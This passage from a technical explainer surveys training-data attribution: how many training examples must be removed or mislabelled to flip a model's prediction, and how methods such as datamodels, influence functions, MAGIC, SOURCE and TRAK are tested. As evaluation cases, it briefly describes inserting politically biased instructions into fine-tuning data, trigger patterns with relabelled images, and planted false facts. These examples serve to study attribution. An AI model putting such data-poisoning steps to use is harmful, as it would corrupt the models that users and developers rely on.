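Two other results suggest that the datamodels identify images that predictions really depend on. Removing up to 2,560 images that the datamodels gave zero weight had almost no effect on the margin, even though this is ten times as many images as it took to flip half the predictions. The predicted and actual changes in margin also had a correlation of 0.96 across removals of many sizes, chosen in several ways. Datamodels fitted to one network design predicted the effects of removals on a larger design, ResNet-18, though less accurately. The sets are therefore not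 entirely specific to one design, but a set that flips a prediction in one design may not be enough to flip it in another.

### Mislabelling instead of removing

To study mislabelling, Ilyas and colleagues found the wrong class that networks scored highest for each test image. They gave that label to the top 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 training images in the datamodel's ranking, trained 20 networks each time, and interpolated as before. For half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough to change the prediction, about a sixth or a seventh of the number of removals needed.

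They explain the gap by how each change affects the evidence. Removing a small set of images flips a prediction only if that set was necessary for it. When many other images support the same answer, deleting a few dozen makes little difference. Mislabelled images give the network consistent evidence for the wrong class, which can outweigh the remaining support. A test image can therefore withstand many removals and still be easy to flip with wrong labels. Relabelling has an advantage in logistic regression for a similar reason, since a new label shifts the parameters more than a deletion does.

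The figure of 35 could probably be lower. The images were ranked by weights that measure the effect of including each one, and the best images to remove aren't necessarily the best to mislabel, just as the two rankings differ in logistic regression. The search also tried only one wrong class for each test image.

### An average over many networks

Unlike the penalised logistic regressions, a deep network also depends on the random seed, which determines its initial parameters and the order of the training examples, so two networks trained on identical data can classify a test image differently. Ilyas and colleagues flip the sign of the average margin across all the networks that a training procedure might produce, rather than the prediction of one network already trained.

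The average margin can be negative even when most networks classify the image correctly. Suppose that after a removal, 12 of 20 retrained networks have a margin of 1 and the other 8 have a margin of −2. The average is −0.2, so the prediction counts as flipped, although 60% of the networks are still correct. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat zero as a natural threshold. The share of networks that misclassify the image would be easier to interpret, and it can be computed from the same 20 networks.

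Removing a training example can also change predictions in ways their average doesn't show. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose measuring how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution made predictions vary much more from run to run, but moved their average only modestly, and less than removing a different example did. They also found training images of handwritten digits that had a large effect on the variance but little on the mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

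Removing some training examples could make a reliable prediction depend on the random seed while the average margin stays positive. A search for the data support would not count this as a flip, but someone worried about a single network's decision might well want to know about it.

### Flipping one particular network

Retraining one network with a new seed after removing or relabelling training points changes both the data and the randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no attribution method can predict the part of the change in the prediction that comes from the seed.

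A single retraining run is therefore weak evidence that removing a set of images changed a prediction. Suppose 5% of the networks trained on the full data misclassify a certain test image. If someone removes 14 sets of irrelevant training images in turn, retraining once with a new seed each time, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 14 networks will misclassify the image. A fairer check would train many networks with and without a given set and compare how often they misclassify the image.

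Ilyas and Engstrom suggest fixing the seed, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that the same training data always produces the same network. The removal number of a single network is then well defined again. However, deleting an example from a list can shift later examples into different batches, which has much the same effect as changing the seed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, avoid this by leaving removed examples in place with a weight of zero.

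Even with a fixed seed, the removal number can be misleading. In many standard training routines, a tiny change in the weight of one example alters the final network erratically. Removing a single unrelated image could then flip a prediction that is close to the threshold, giving a removal number of 1 even though the prediction didn't rely on that image. If removing the same set of images flips the prediction under most seeds, the cause is probably the data rather than unstable training.

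The randomness also affects the rankings that a search starts from. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Influence functions and two other common methods gave one of those images very different scores in the two runs, so a search based on them could propose a different flipping set each time.

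Panda and colleagues define influence in terms of statistical testing. Their definition compares the loss on the test point between runs trained on the full data and runs trained without a certain set of training points. The set is influential if it's easy to tell from the loss which kind of run produced it. A set has no influence if removing it makes no more difference than changing the seed.

This definition does not always give a single correct ranking. Suppose removing point A raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing point B raises it by a full point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who will retrain only once would do better to remove A, while someone who will train many networks and keep the best would do better to remove B. Panda and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in the limit of many similar training steps.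 The test then reduces to distinguishing two normal distributions, and the distance between their means gives each set a single score.

Running the test directly would take hundreds of training runs per set, so their method estimates the score from a single run. At many points during training, it compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of batches that contain the set and batches that don't. They tested it by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B on instructions that included 50 written to make it more negative about Joe Biden. The top fifth of their ranking contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for a method that uses only averages. Their scores also varied less across three training runs.

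These scores could make a search more stable, but they don't measure whether a prediction flips. If the margin barely varies between runs, removing a set of training points can cause a small drop that is easy to detect but still leaves the margin far above zero.

### Near-duplicates and rare examples

Some predictions depend on few training images because the training set contains almost the same picture. The training images with the largest datamodel weights usually look like the test image, so Ilyas and colleagues used them to search for overlap between the training and test sets. They showed nine annotators each CIFAR-10 test image alongside its highest-weighted training images. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators marked at least one training image as showing the same object or scene.

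Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found near-duplicates for only 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, and they cite another team's count of 8%. The counts differ partly because the teams used different criteria for near-duplicates. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Barz and Denzler found near-duplicates for 10% of test images.

Removing a near-duplicate of a test image is most likely to change the prediction when the image is unusual and little else in the training set resembles it. If the image shows an ordinary plane against a blue sky, hundreds of other training images support the right answer, and networks will probably still get it right without the duplicate. Ilyas and colleagues do not report how many of the smallest sets contain near-duplicates.

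Rare examples may be the more general cause. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested a theory Feldman had proposed a year earlier. According to the theory, image collections contain many rare subgroups, such as an uncommon kind of object or an odd viewpoint, and some of them have only one image in the training set. A network can't infer that image's label from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the label. It can then classify test images from the same subgroup, and those predictions depend on that one training image.

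Measuring this directly would require retraining many times without each training image, which for 50,000 images means millions of networks. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they compared how often networks trained with and without the training image classified the test image correctly. Ilyas and colleagues later proved that, with enough networks trained on random halves of the training set, this comparison gives the same weights, up to scale, as an unpenalised datamodel fitted to right and wrong answers.

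In the ImageNet experiment, a training image counted as memorised if networks classified it correctly at least 25 percentage points more often when they had trained on it. For 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, including a single memorised image in training raised accuracy by at least 15 points. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the training and test images looked clearly alike. This supports the theory, but it doesn't mean that 2.9% of predictions have a removal number of 1, because most networks may still classify a test image correctly after a 15-point drop in accuracy.

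The theory also predicts that a training algorithm often cannot distinguish the only example of a rare subgroup from an outlier or a wrong label, because nothing else in the data supports any of them. If removing one training image flips a prediction, that image may therefore be an error or a valuable example, and someone has to look at it to find out which. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%, so deleting everything that looks like an outlier would do more harm than deleting images at random.

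Memorisation also seems to happen in the layers before the last one. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, using features from a network already trained on all the data, they failed completely to detect memorised examples. This may partly explain why influence functions did poorly at finding flipping sets, since Ilyas and colleagues computed them only for the last layer. It also casts doubt on the removal counts of Su and colleagues, who kept their network's features fixed.

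### Reducing the number of training runs

Training 300,000 networks is excessive if the goal is to examine one prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom reduced the computation to the equivalent of three to five training runs per test point, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for a small CIFAR-10 network.

The method calculates the influence function exactly for a single network with a fixed seed. It does not need an inverse Hessian or the assumption that training has reached a minimum. It starts from the effect of the final parameters on the test loss and works backwards through every training step, using the chain rule to find how much each example's weight contributed at that step. Adding up an example's contributions gives the derivative of the test loss with respect to its weight.

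When a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set was removed, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97. The predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data grew, because the estimate is a straight-line extrapolation. The training routine also has to be smooth enough for the derivative to be useful. One workaround is to start from a network that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but the calculation then ignores the influence of those early steps.

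These rank correlations are Linear Datamodeling Scores, which are computed from random removals of training examples. They therefore don't show that the method would find small sets that flip a prediction, or correctly estimate the size of those sets. Researchers now often test attribution methods by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes as standard.

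Whether the newer method saves computation depends on how many predictions one studies. It can also estimate average behaviour if one repeats it with several seeds. With 20 seeds for each of 300 test images, it takes the equivalent of 18,000 to 30,000 training runs, far fewer than the datamodels needed. With 20 seeds for each of all 10,000 test images, it takes the equivalent of at least 600,000 runs, more than fitting datamodels takes.

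Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for many test images by running the backward calculation on weighted combinations of them and reconstructing the individual influences from the results. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, the full method takes 500 backward calculations and reached a rank correlation of 0.91 after random removals of 1%. With 100 calculations, the correlation was 0.45, and with 50 it was 0.34. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it similarly fell from 0.995 to 0.55 and 0.39. Combining test examples worked better than the alternatives they tried with the same amount of computation, but rankings this inaccurate would probably produce flipping sets far larger than necessary.

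## Removal and retraining as a test of attribution methods

Ilyas and colleagues compared datamodels with other attribution methods by counting how many top-ranked images they had to remove before a prediction flipped. This comparison is now a standard test. Researchers rank the training points with each method, remove the highest-ranked ones, retrain, and count how many test points the new model misclassifies. A method is better if removing fewer of its top-ranked points flips more predictions.

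Each confirmed flip gives only an upper bound on a removal number. Nobody knows the true removal numbers for ordinary deep networks, so the test shows which method gives the tightest bounds but not how far those bounds are from the true numbers. Unlike the Linear Datamodeling Score, the test can reward a method that chooses points as a group.

### The usual protocol

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, trained each model with five random seeds and picked 100 test points that all five runs classified correctly. For each test point and method, they removed sets of the top-ranked training points and retrained with three seeds for each set. They tried up to six set sizes in increasing order, stopping once the prediction flipped. A prediction counted as flipped if the retrained models misclassified the test point on average.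 Without stopping early, testing one method on one data set would take 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 training runs.

Requiring all five runs to be right excludes many predictions that depend on the seed, so the share of flips is probably lower than in a random sample of test points. The test also covers only correct predictions, so it doesn't measure how many removals would correct a mistake.

Trying six sizes also gives each prediction six chances to flip because of random seeds alone. Bae and colleagues included a baseline that removes random training points from the test point's class, which helps show how many flips occur without a good ranking.

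Singla and co-authors, in a 2023 paper on attribution for images, used bisection instead of a fixed list of sizes. If removing 1,280 images flips a prediction, the search tries 640, then 320 or 960 depending on the result. Seven steps narrow the answer to within 10 images. This assumes that once a set flips the prediction, every longer list from the same ranking does too. That assumption fails in the earlier regression with cancelling points, where removing one end point flipped the prediction but removing both did not.

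### Image features and the same-class pool

Singla and co-authors also proposed a much simpler ranking, which orders the training images by how similar their features are to those of the test image. The features come from a separate network trained without labels. This method requires no gradients or Hessian, so an attribution method that takes much more computation should beat it.

Similarity alone doesn't show which way a training image pushes the prediction. A photograph of a small dog may resemble a test image of a cat, but removing the photograph would probably make the network more confident that the test image shows a cat. One remedy, which Singla and co-authors used, is to consider removing only training images with the test image's label.

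Restricting removal to training points from the test point's class also makes the comparison fairer in one respect. Some attribution methods strongly favour these points, and deleting any large group of them makes a network less likely to predict that class. Such methods could therefore do well in an unrestricted test without identifying the images that matter most. The restriction gives every method this advantage. However, the test no longer measures whether a method can tell helpful classes from harmful ones, and it excludes any set that would flip the prediction but includes points from other classes.

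### Why influence functions fit deep networks less well

The influence function's derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. A deep network usually has many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well, and training often stops before it reaches any minimum. Researchers put the final parameters into the formula anyway.

The formula also leaves out the order of training. If a network learns from one data set and then from another, applying an influence function requires pooling the two and assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both, although the second stage may have erased part of what the network learned in the first.

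Unfinished training matters most in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In a direction with curvature σ, the influence function multiplies a point's gradient by 1/σ. Bae and colleagues show that after K training steps at learning rate η, a better multiplier is roughly

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, both multipliers are almost exactly 1 at curvature 1. At curvature 0.01, the influence function's multiplier is 100 and the more accurate one is about 9.5, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move far in such a flat direction. The influence function therefore overstates the effect there by a factor of more than ten.

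Many implementations add a constant, called the damping term, to the curvature before inverting it. Bae and colleagues' analysis suggests setting it to 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 in the example. The multipliers then become 0.91 and 9.1, both close to the better values. Their derivation gives a reason for damping and a way to choose the constant without trial and error.

The size of the Hessian is a separate problem. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. EK-FAC, the approximation that Bae and colleagues use, treats each layer separately and represents its curvature with much smaller matrices. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) instead compresses each gradient into a few thousand random combinations of its entries and treats the network as a logistic regression on them. Both methods make the calculation feasible but discard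 information.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation does not assume that training reached a minimum. It treats training as a chain of steps and follows a training point's effect through the chain. Giving the point slightly more weight changes every step whose batch contains it, and each later step modifies that change. The effect on the final parameters is

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon}=-\sum_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\,g_k,\qquad J_k=I-\eta_kH_k$$

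Here B is the batch size, δₖ is the number of times the point appears in batch k, and gₖ and Hₖ are the point's gradient and the batch's Hessian at that step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and curvature 1, every later step shrinks the change by 10%, so about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. At curvature 0.01, about 95% is left. A point's effect can therefore depend on when the network last trained on it, and an influence function cannot represent this dependence.

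Exact unrolling normally requires storing the parameters from every training step. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of exact calculations only for models with up to 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each. It estimates these averages from six saved copies of the model and takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC.

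Bae and colleagues ran the removal test on CIFAR-10, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and RTE, where a fine-tuned BERT model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For a fourth task, they trained a network in two stages, first on handwritten digits at some rotation angles and then on digits at another angle. SOURCE was better than TRAK, influence functions with EK-FAC, TracIn and feature similarity at finding points whose removal flipped predictions. Its lead was larger on the two-stage task.

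The removal test and the Linear Datamodeling Score sometimes ranked attribution methods differently. When Bae and colleagues averaged each method's scores over ten networks, SOURCE had the highest Linear Datamodeling Score on every task except CIFAR-10, where it still came first in the removal test.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, differentiates through the whole training run without SOURCE's approximations. It calculates a *metagradient*, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, in this case the weight of each training example. Chen and colleagues note that one metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data.

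MAGIC's predictions also have the right scale. Ilyas and Engstrom could compare its predicted losses directly with the true ones, but had to rescale the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC first. Scale matters for a search that adds up estimates until they reach a threshold.

Even an exact derivative may give the wrong number of removals. In the 100-point example, the influence function is the exact derivative, but it gives 26 removals instead of 21.

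### Ranking by lost information

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, by Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), doesn't estimate how much a removal would change the prediction. It estimates how much more uncertain the prediction would become. The method approximates the trained network with a Gaussian process, a model that gives a variance along with each prediction. The information lost by removing a set S is

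$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{variance at the test point without } S}{\text{variance at the test point with all the data}}$$

The method adds one point at a time to the set and recalculates the variance after each addition, so it accounts for similarity between points.

The method would have found the smallest flipping set in the earlier regression, which adaptive greedy search missed because the set's two identical points at input 6 masked each other. In a one-feature regression, ignoring the method's prior assumptions about the slope, the variance is inversely proportional to the sum of the squared inputs. That sum is 100 with all the data, 64 without one of the twin points and 96 without the near point. Removing a twin therefore loses 0.22 units of information, while removing the near point loses only 0.02, so the method picks one twin and then the other.

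However, the variance depends only on the inputs. The method would still have chosen the twins if they had pulled the prediction down instead of up, and removing them would then have moved the prediction away from the threshold. A same-class pool therefore suits this method particularly well, because it supplies the label information missing from the score.

Tailor and colleagues used such a pool and adapted the rest of the protocol from Bae and colleagues. They retrained from the same starting parameters each time and repeated the experiment with five seeds. They tested the information-loss score and two faster variants against TRAK, influence functions with EK-FAC, feature similarity and gradient products.

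| Data | Test points | Training points removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 200 to 1,200 | new methods ahead at every size, TRAK very close |
| Fashion-MNIST, a quarter of the training set | 100 | 50 to 300 | new methods well ahead at every size, EK-FAC next |
| RTE, BERT | 50 | 20 to 120 | EK-FAC best at small sizes, two of the three new methods competitive at larger ones |

These removals are large. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 1,200 takes out almost a quarter of the class. The smallest removal tested, 200 images, is near the number whose removal flipped half the predictions in the datamodels study, so this test can't show which method is best at finding very small sets.

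The comparison may also slightly favour the new methods. Tailor and colleagues tuned their noise setting on separate test points to produce large changes in the margin after removals. But they set the damping for EK-FAC by a standard rule and ran TRAK on a single network, although its designers combine several.

In another experiment, they used predictions that probably had small flipping sets. They added a small pattern, different for each class, to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (50 per class) and relabelled those images as the next class. The network then misclassified nearly every test image with one of these patterns. Removing the 50 training images with the same pattern as a test image should undo the effect, so the removal number for that prediction would be 50 or less.

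| Method | Share of the 50 images among its top 50 |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
| Feature similarity | 98.5% |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 5.8% |
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

TRAK had nearly matched the new methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but did no better than chance here. A method that does well in the removal test may therefore still miss a small flipping set when there is one.

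### Fine-tuned language models

With large language models, even fine-tuning once for every question and removal size takes too much computation. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore removed one set of examples for all its test questions together. The method fine-tunes 100 slightly altered copies of a model. It ranks a training example highly if the loss on that example tends to rise and fall with the loss on the test question across the copies.

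Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 worked mathematics problems and chose 2,000 test questions that it answered correctly with three different seeds. They summed each training example's attribution scores over all 2,000 questions, removed between 500 and 3,000 of the highest-scoring examples, and retrained the model. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 instruction-following examples, using 200 test questions and removing between 5,000 and 17,500 training examples.

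On mathematics, removing examples by DAUNCE's ranking made the model fail more questions than removing them by the ranking from LoGra, an influence method that compresses gradients. On instruction following, DAUNCE was slightly less effective than LoGra at 5,000 removals and much more effective at larger sizes. By 17,500 removals, only an eighth of the fine-tuning data remained, so some of the failures could simply be due to having so little data.

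Removing one set for all the questions reduced the work on mathematics from 36,000 fine-tuning runs per method to 18. But it doesn't measure the removal number of any one answer. If 100 questions each depend on a separate set of five training examples, a perfect joint ranking would need 500 removals to flip them all, although each has a removal number of five. Adding up scores also favours examples that help many questions a little, so the three examples that decide one unusual question may never reach the top of the list. A flip after 500 joint removals shows only that the question's removal number is probably no more than 500.

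In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) came closer to individual answers by planting false facts. They chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada. In half of the training examples whose answer was the first entity, they replaced it with the second. One altered example gave Canada as the country where caciocavallo cheese was created. The full training set had 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts.

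After fine-tuning, Jiao and colleagues kept only the test questions for which the model gave the planted answer in all five attempts. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the model, and measured how often it still gave the planted answer.

| Ranking method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
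| Feature similarity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient product, ignoring length | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not tested |

A lower rate is better. Comparing only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, lowered the rate from 32.5% to 1% on the largest model. One likely reason is that a few examples with very large gradients otherwise rank highly for every question.

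With every method, most of the planted answers disappeared after ten examples per entity were removed. This is surprising, because each pair had about 60 false examples on average, so about 50 remained. The way Jiao and colleagues chose the questions may explain part of the drop. On all the held-out questions, the models gave the planted answer only 9% to 44% of the time, and the test kept only those where one trained model did so consistently. Retraining on the full data with a new seed might also have changed some of these answers. The table has no such control and no random removals, so it is better evidence about which method works best than about how many examples an answer depends on.

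Attribution is harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They varied the number of documents that stated each fact and checked what share of these documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%.

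Part of the explanation, familiar from logistic regression, is that the gradient of the usual loss almost vanishes when the model confidently predicts a word in a training document. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the word. A model trained on a fact many times is likely to predict it confidently, so every document that states the fact seems unimportant.

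Yu and colleagues remove the factor by using the log-odds of each word instead of the usual loss. They also score a document by its most influential words rather than averaging over all of them. In a hard case with 50 documents per fact and many misleading ones, a simple gradient product went from finding 1% of the right documents to all of them. On an existing benchmark of real facts, the log-odds change improved the results of removal and retraining by up to 4.9 times.

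Suppose 50 training documents state a fact, and any few of them are enough to teach it to a model. Nearly all 50 must then be removed before the model's answer changes. If an attribution method's ranking finds only half of them, removing that half would leave the answer unchanged, and the removal test would score the ranking no better than one that finds none.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also uses removal and retraining, to test whether language models learn a grammatical pattern partly from sentences that don't show it directly. In all 75 pairs of models, removing such sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random group. The planted-fact test lacks this kind of control, but the result here concerns whole grammatical patterns rather than individual outputs.

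### What it would mean to flip generated text

As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured how many training points must be removed to change a single output of a text-generating model. The closest results are for BERT on RTE, where the output is one of two classes.

The amount of computation explains only part of this gap. Pan and colleagues used 18 fine-tuning runs to test 2,000 questions together, and the same number would be enough to test one question with its own ranking. One question is too few to compare methods but enough to examine a disputed answer. Pretraining data is much harder to study because every check would mean retraining the model from scratch. But a search limited to fine-tuning data can't flip an answer that the model already gave before fine-tuning.

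Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a flip. For a classifier, a flip is a change in the predicted class. For generated text, counting any change in wording as a flip would make almost every long output look fragile. Suppose retraining with a new seed has a 1% chance of changing each word of a 200-word answer, independently of the others. Even with no data removed, the chance that the whole answer stays the same is about 13%.

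It is more useful to count a flip only when the text changes in a way that matters. In mathematics, a program can check whether the final answer is still correct, however the model words its solution. Jiao and colleagues look for a particular short answer, so a change to another wrong answer counts as a flip, as does a change to the correct one. For a refusal or an insult, a second classifier would have to judge the text, and its mistakes could be counted as flips.

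Another option is to examine one word at a fixed position. Choosing the next word is a classification with a very large number of classes, so the margin between the chosen word and the runner-up works as it does for images. This suits a yes-or-no answer or a name, but is less suitable when the runner-up is a synonym, because the word can then change while the meaning stays the same.

A model's words are also often sampled at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same model can answer a question differently each time. A flip could then mean that the probability of a certain kind of answer falls below one half. Requiring the same answer in all five of five attempts, as Jiao and colleagues do when choosing questions, is much stricter. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it in all five attempts only 59% of the time, so removing points that barely affect the model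 could appear to flip the answer.
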